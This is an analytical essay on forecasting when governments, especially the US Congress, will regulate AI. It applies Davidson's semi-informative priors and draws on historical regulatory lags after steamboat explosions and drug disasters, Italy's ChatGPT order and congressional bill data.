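*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, shows how a forecast can combine several reference classes and starting dates while acknowledging that they disagree. It estimates when researchers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. Davidson deliberately ignored evidence about how close AI systems were to AGI and asked what someone could reasonably believe if, since 1956, they had known only how much effort researchers were making and that the researchers had not yet succeeded.

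Davidson began with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has failed to happen in *n* trials, the rule gives a 1 in *n* + 2 chance that it will happen in the next. Treating each of the 64 years since 1956 as a failed trial gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20 per cent chance by the end of 2036. But in 1956 the same rule would have given an even chance of AGI within a year and a 91 per cent chance within ten. Davidson considered this absurd for such an ambitious project.

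The solution was to replace the even chance in the first year with a lower figure drawn from reference classes. Davidson used four.

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | Davidson's view of its relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | 1 in 300, or 1 in 50 on an optimistic reading | Most informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat informative |
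| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least informative |

The mathematical conjectures had the best data but the least relevance, a conflict that makes Reichenbach's advice hard to follow for technologies. Davidson combined the classes by judgement rather than with a formula, and settled on 1 in 300, with a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. He described all the underlying arguments as fairly weak.

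Davidson also tested starting dates as early as 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work. With a first-year chance of 1 in 100, the probability of AGI by 2036 was 12 per cent if the count began in 2000, 8.9 per cent from 1956, 3.3 per cent from 1650 and 0.22 per cent from 5000 BC. With a first-year chance of 1 in 1,000, it was 1.5 per cent from either 2000 or 1956, because years of failure change the estimate little when early success already seemed unlikely.

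The figure of 0.22 per cent for a 5000 BC start date was based on the assumption that a Bronze Age year offered as good a chance of success as a modern one. Davidson therefore gave ancient years less weight, using estimates of population, economic growth or technological progress, which raised the figure to between 4 and 5 per cent. A forecaster of regulation could similarly give little weight to the years between Dartmouth and the first widely used AI products, instead of choosing between 1956 and 2012 as the start date.

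In the final step, Davidson gave each version of the calculation an initial weight, then reduced the weight of those that had made AGI by 2020 more likely. One test gave equal weight to first-year chances of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. After 64 years without AGI, the 1 in 10 version had only 7 per cent of the total weight, and the combined estimate for AGI by 2036 fell from 9.5 to 5.4 per cent. Davidson's overall estimate was 8 per cent by 2036, with plausible alternatives from 1 to 18 per cent. These figures are of historical interest, as an example of the method, because they left out what AI systems could do even in 2021.

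### Applying the method to an AI statute

Davidson suggested that the framework could in principle apply to political questions, such as when the United States might have a socialist revolution. Applied to a federal AI statute, the framework gives every future year some probability, so it avoids the empty gap between 4 and 34 years.

In the version Davidson mostly used, a first-year chance of 1 in *N* gives an even chance of success within *N* − 1 years. After *n* years without success, the chance for the next year is 1 in *N* + *n*. A median lag of 27 years therefore means a first-year chance of 1 in 28, and a median of 1 year means 1 in 2, which is Laplace's original rule. The results below assume that no statute counts as a success by the end of 2026.

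| AI's starting event | Median lag | Years without a statute | Chance in 2027 | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth, 1956 | 27 | 70 | 1% | 9% |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 27 | 14 | 2% | 20% |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 1 | 4 | 17% | 67% |

In the ChatGPT row, the lags from public use give a 67 per cent chance of a statute by 2036, whereas taken literally they gave no chance before 2056. The difference comes from the assumed shape of the curve. A curve with a median of 1 year implies that only about 3 per cent of technologies wait 34 years or more for a statute, but two of the five did, so 67 per cent is probably too high as a reading of the historical record. The curve with a median of 27 years fits its five lags much better, since it implies that about a quarter of technologies wait 83 years or more, and one of the five did.

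The definition of a trial has a smaller effect. Laplace's rule gives 67 per cent over the next ten years if each year is a trial, and about 63 per cent over the next five Congresses if each two-year Congress is a trial.

Davidson was suspicious of Laplace's rule for questions like this because it implies that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. Davidson's counterexample was a building that has stood for a month. Most buildings last much longer, so nobody expects it to be knocked down a month later. Similarly, Congress took decades to regulate railways, which is a reason to expect a longer wait for AI regulation than AI's first four years would suggest.

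### Is it reasonable to average the results?

The nine dates in the grid average 2035, but this figure has no clear meaning, even though it looks sensible. It mixes dates for a first statute with dates for a dedicated regulator, so no event could show whether it was right. It also includes forecasts for the 1980s that failed long ago.

The average also depends on how many versions someone lists. The 2017 publication of the transformer is another possible starting date for AI as an invention. Including it adds forecasts of 2044, 2048 and 2100, which moves the average from 2035 to 2042 even though the five technologies and their dates stay the same.

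Averaging is easier to defend when every version of the forecast answers the same question and the forecaster states the weights and averages probabilities instead of dates. The three estimates of the chance of a federal statute by the end of 2036 (9, 20 and 67 per cent) meet these conditions, and with equal weights they average 32 per cent.

Those weights should then change to reflect the time that has passed without a statute, as Davidson's did. The Dartmouth version gave a 28 per cent chance that no statute would have arrived by now, the AlexNet version 66 per cent and the ChatGPT version 20 per cent. Adjusting for this raises AlexNet's weight to 58 per cent, lowers Dartmouth's to 24 per cent and ChatGPT's to 18 per cent, and brings the combined forecast down to 25 per cent. Rejecting the Dartmouth version would give a combined forecast of 31 per cent.

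Five technologies are far too few to justify a forecast as precise as 25 to 31 per cent. A forecaster who trusted only the ChatGPT version would say 67 per cent, and nothing in the historical record shows that equal starting weights are better. The average is still useful because it states what someone believes after giving some credit to each starting date, and a critic can change a weight and see the effect. The average can't be combined in the same way with a forecast for a dedicated regulator, so someone who needs to know about both needs two forecasts.

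## Do the causes of regulation predict its timing better than an average does?

Averaging past lags ignores why each government acted when it did. The main alternative is to identify what usually causes governments to act, then look for signs of those causes. The usual candidates are disasters, existing legal powers, public attention, demand from industry, and rivalry between states. Each has sped up regulation somewhere, but each has also been present when rules came late or not at all.

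### Disasters

Policymakers tend to support regulation only after several high-profile failures, according to *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI regulation in the United States. The history of American steamboats is a good test of this claim because it includes disasters that led to no law.

Robert Fulton's steamboat began running on the Hudson River in 1807. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) examines how Congress responded to later boiler explosions. An explosion on the *Aetna* killed 13 people in New York harbour in 1824, and a bill in the House did not pass. About 60 people died on the *Helen McGregor* in 1830. The government then paid for experiments on boilers, but a bill requiring inspections failed in 1832. The Senate passed a safety bill early in 1838. That April the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati, killing about 150 people,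 and the House finally acted.

| Event | Deaths | Next major federal law | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Aetna* explosion, 1824 | 13 | Steamboat Act, 1838 | 14 years |
| *Helen McGregor* explosion, 1830 | about 60 | Steamboat Act, 1838 | 8 years |
| *Moselle* explosion, April 1838 | about 150 | Steamboat Act, 1838 | under 3 months |
| *Henry Clay* disaster, July 1852 | at least 70 | Steamboat Act, 1852 | 33 days |
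| *Sultana* explosion, April 1865 | more than 1,700 | Steamboat Act, 1871 | almost 6 years |
| *Titanic* sinking, April 1912 | about 1,500 | Radio Act, 1912 | 4 months |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide poisonings, autumn 1937 | 107 | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | about 8 months |

The number of deaths doesn't predict the wait for regulation well. The *Sultana* disaster killed more people than any other event in the table, but newspapers were focused on Lincoln's assassination and the end of the Civil War. The disaster also involved violations of existing rules, so it was less obvious that Congress needed to write new ones.

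A better guide is whether legislators already had a proposal. The Senate had passed its steamboat bill before the *Moselle* exploded. It had also approved the international radio convention of 1906 twelve days before the *Titanic* sank, and the United States needed a new law to carry it out. A bill to replace the 1906 food and drug law had been before Congress for four years when Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine dissolved in a poisonous relative of antifreeze, killed people, many of them children. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the bill's supporters and critics had settled most of their arguments but that Congress had stalled. The deaths got the bill moving and led Congress to require companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

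Counting from a disaster still requires choosing which disaster. The Steamboat Act of 1838 came 14 years after one explosion, 8 years after another and less than 3 months after a third. Historians usually credit the last one before the law, which makes governments look quick to respond.

### How many disasters brought no law?

Nobody has a full list of disasters that led to no law, but the steamboat data allow a partial count. Multiplying Langlois and colleagues' explosion rates by the traffic on the western rivers gives about 76 explosions from 1825 to 1837. They killed roughly 650 people before Congress passed a law. From 1825 to 1852 there were about 240 explosions and two laws. Most of the explosions were small, so they were not all equally likely to lead to a law. But a forecaster who starts from the famous disasters will leave out nearly all the others.

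The laws also came without a rise in the danger to each traveller. Deaths per mile travelled fell by about half between the late 1820s and the years around 1850, but traffic grew so much that deaths per year rose about ninefold. AI could follow the same pattern, with incidents becoming more common and leading to laws even as each use becomes safer.

Medicines and food provide more exceptions, many of them listed in the FDA's *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law*. In 1989 doctors linked a dietary supplement, L-tryptophan, to an outbreak that caused more than 1,500 illnesses and 38 deaths. The FDA recalled the supplement and banned imports using powers it already had. Yet Congress tightened drug law in 1962 after thalidomide caused birth defects in thousands of babies in western Europe, even though the FDA had kept the drug off the American market. A forecaster watching only for disasters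 at home would have failed to predict the 1962 law.

The 1906 food and drug law followed no single disaster. A first national bill failed in 1880, and members of Congress introduced more than 100 others over the next 25 years. Public support grew after government chemists studied food preservatives and Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described the filth in Chicago's meatpacking plants.

### How likely is an AI disaster?

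A forecaster who uses disasters to predict when regulation will come first has to predict the disaster. In its survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance of one by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the general public 35 per cent. Experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035, and a one in four chance that it will come by 2031.

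Multiplying the experts' figures gives a chance of about 31 per cent by 2035 and 16 per cent by 2031. These results are approximate, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. On these figures, a disaster of this size by 2035 is less likely than not, although "even odds by 2035" is easy to misread as a 50 per cent chance.

Such an event might not lead to an AI law. Forecasters most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and Congress could respond with rules for power companies or software security instead. Investigators might also need months to establish that AI caused it.

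Estimates of AI risk that define catastrophe differently can't replace these figures. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome. That definition of catastrophe included intangible harms such as the collapse of democratic norms, which would have no clear date from which to count a government's response.

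### Existing powers

Officials can act fastest when they don't need a new law. On 30 March 2023, 120 days after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to limit its use of personal data. Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) records that the authority's president issued the order alone that day as a matter of urgency, and that the other members ratified it nine days later. On 11 April they agreed to suspend it once OpenAI had met seven conditions, such as giving people a way to object to the use of their data.

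The legal power alone does not explain the timing, because every EU country had the same data protection regulation and Italy was the first to use it this way. A data breach ten days before the order probably contributed. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) notes that the breach, on 20 March, let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations.

In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million, but a court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. The court decided only that Italy lacked jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged breaches, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026).

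China's figure of 258 days is also correct, but it is the time until the rules on generative AI took effect. The government had issued them in July 2023 and, according to PwC (2023), had published a draft on 11 April. That was day 132, though the 2026 analyst put it at about day 170. China could move quickly partly because it had regulated algorithms and "deep synthesis" (AI-generated or altered media) the year before. Chambers' *A Quick Glance at China's First Regulatory Endeavour on Generative AI* (2023) found that the new measures mostly applied existing legal requirements and added no substantial obligations.

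Existing powers can bring forward the first binding order, but they can also make a statute less urgent, as the NIH guidelines probably did for genetic engineering. A forecaster who learns that officials already have broad powers should therefore expect an earlier order and perhaps a later statute.

### Public attention

The 2026 analyst who measured AI's lags also studied public attention, using Google searches, a database of news coverage and a hand-made list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025. AI regulatory events of all kinds rose from 1.8 a year before ChatGPT's release to 12 a year afterwards. News coverage of AI was unusually positive at the time, which counts against the idea that only alarm leads to regulation.

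Searches seemed to matter more than the amount of coverage, which did not improve predictions of regulatory activity once the analyst allowed for search interest. But the tests could not show whether attention leads to regulation or whether attention, laws and AI's abilities were all simply rising together. Some of the later events, including the EU's AI Act, also came from work that began before ChatGPT.

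AI has also drawn wide attention without new rules following. In 2016, people around the world watched AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat a champion at the board game Go, and the analyst knew of no direct regulatory response. Even if attention causes regulation, a forecaster can't use a count of all kinds of regulatory events to predict whether the next one will be guidance or a statute.

### Industry demand and rivalry between states

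Companies can speed up regulation when they expect to gain from it. America's largest meatpackers at first opposed federal inspection. After *The Jungle* damaged trust in their products, they came to support inspection as a way to win customers back, provided taxpayers paid for it, and Congress passed an inspection law within months. By contrast, manufacturers and advertisers fought the drug bill of 1933, and it took five years to pass.

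Some companies want rules for their competitors. In the 1860s Britain's carriage trade and railways pressed for limits on steam vehicles on the roads. The Locomotive Act of 1865 set a speed limit of four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. The Act also covered petrol cars when they appeared in the 1880s, so the lag for cars is about minus 20 years. In 1896 Parliament dropped the walking requirement and raised the speed limit. A forecaster therefore needs to know which companies want regulation and which companies they want it to apply to.

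Rivalry between states has both slowed American AI regulation and helped bring it about. According to CSIS, the Trump administration set out to win the AI race against China mainly by removing rules it considered burdensome. But concern about foreign rivals was also the legal basis for the June 2026 directive against Anthropic, which came only days after Fable 5's release. A forecaster who knew that the rivalry was intense could not have predicted from that which effect it would have.

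### Why do American AI bills stall?

Even when there is pressure for a law, it still has to pass Congress. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* lists the two chambers, the committee system and a separately elected president as obstacles even to regulation that the public supports. Khan, Rushdi and Akengin tried to measure these obstacles in *From Proposals to Enactment*, which they presented in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They collected 150 AI bills introduced in Congress between 2017 and August 2025. Of these, 89 had stalled in committee and three had passed, none of which were about AI safety.

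The researchers report that 4.23 per cent of the bills reached a final outcome, compared with 6.25 per cent of bills on all subjects. But their counts show three bills passed and one rejected, which is 4 out of 150, or 2.7 per cent. Both figures may also be too low. The Congress that began in January 2025 lasts until January 2027, so its pending bills were censored cases that could still reach an outcome after the data ended.

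Their most surprising finding was that bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall, which the researchers suggest is because broader coalitions lead to longer debate. The p-value was 0.027, meaning that if sponsors made no difference, chance would produce a pattern at least this strong about 3 per cent of the time. However, the researchers tested twelve factors. If none of them mattered and the tests were independent, there would be about a 28 per cent chance of at least one result this strong. They report correcting for this, but it is unclear whether 0.027 is the figure before or after the correction. If it is the figure before, the result would not be statistically significant after correction.

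*The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, a follow-up by much the same team (Khan, Akengin and colleagues), examined 1,419 AI bills from all 50 states. Referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a floor vote, and agreement between the parties was the decisive factor in whether a bill then became law. States enacted AI laws at eight times the federal rate. If Congress works similarly, a forecaster should pay less attention to how many AI bills exist than to whether one has left committee with support from both parties. None of the three main proposals on frontier AI had done so by early December 2026.

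### Do causes give dates?

The causes above mostly support conditional forecasts. For example, it is reasonable to expect that Congress will probably act within a year if an AI accident kills 50 Americans while a suitable bill is ready. To turn that into a date, a forecaster needs the chance of such an accident in each year and the chance that a bill will be ready, and these are no easier to estimate than the lag.

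Causes predict timing better than an average does when the condition has already been met and the deadline is close. In May 1838, the Senate had passed a steamboat bill and the *Moselle* had just exploded. Those two facts were better grounds for expecting a law that year than any set of past lags. A forecast based on them could still have been wrong, since the *Helen McGregor* explosion had also shocked the country and the bill that followed had failed.

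Over a longer period, a forecaster can use both methods by starting from the historical range and adjusting it for current evidence. Suppose the question is whether Congress will pass a safety statute for frontier AI by the end of 2036. The earlier calculations, based on five past technologies, gave a chance of 9, 20 or 67 per cent, depending on which event is treated as AI's starting point, and a weighted average of 25 per cent.

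The first adjustment is for what is happening now. In December 2026 the evidence for a law includes three detailed proposals and an incoming Congress whose members are keen to act. The evidence against includes a possible presidential veto and a system of voluntary agreements that may make a law seem less necessary. The forecaster asks how much more likely this mixture would be if a law were coming by 2036 than if it were not. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the answer is three times. The calculation uses odds:

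new odds = old odds × 3

A 25 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 3, so the new odds are 3 to 3, or 50 per cent.

| Chance from the historical record | Chance after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| 9% (count from Dartmouth) | 23% |
| 20% (count from AlexNet) | 43% |
| 25% (weighted average) | 50% |
| 67% (count from ChatGPT) | 86% |

The adjustment raises every figure, but the gap between the lowest and highest widens from 58 to 63 points. The choice of starting event therefore matters as much as before.

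The multiplier of three is easy to exaggerate, because pending bills are weaker evidence than they seem. Congress considered more than 100 food and drug bills before it passed one. Public concern, new bills and keen new members of Congress are also not independent signs, so giving each its own multiplier would count the same development several times and push the forecast too high.

The second step is to split the forecast according to whether a disaster happens. The experts' figures imply a chance of 31 per cent by 2035, or roughly one in three by the end of 2036. Suppose the forecaster thinks that a disaster would raise the chance of a statute to 80 per cent. The chance without a disaster must then be 35 per cent, because the two have to average 50:

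(1/3 × 80%) + (2/3 × 35%) = 50%

The 50 per cent chance already accounts for possible disasters, because railways had them too and their lag reflects them. The risk of an AI disaster should raise the overall forecast only if AI is more prone to disasters than the technologies in the reference class were, or if Congress would react to one more strongly.

Splitting the forecast also makes the forecaster state in advance how much a disaster would change it. If one happened in 2028, the forecast would rise from about 50 to 80 per cent, and a critic could check whether the forecaster had kept to that figure or overreacted.
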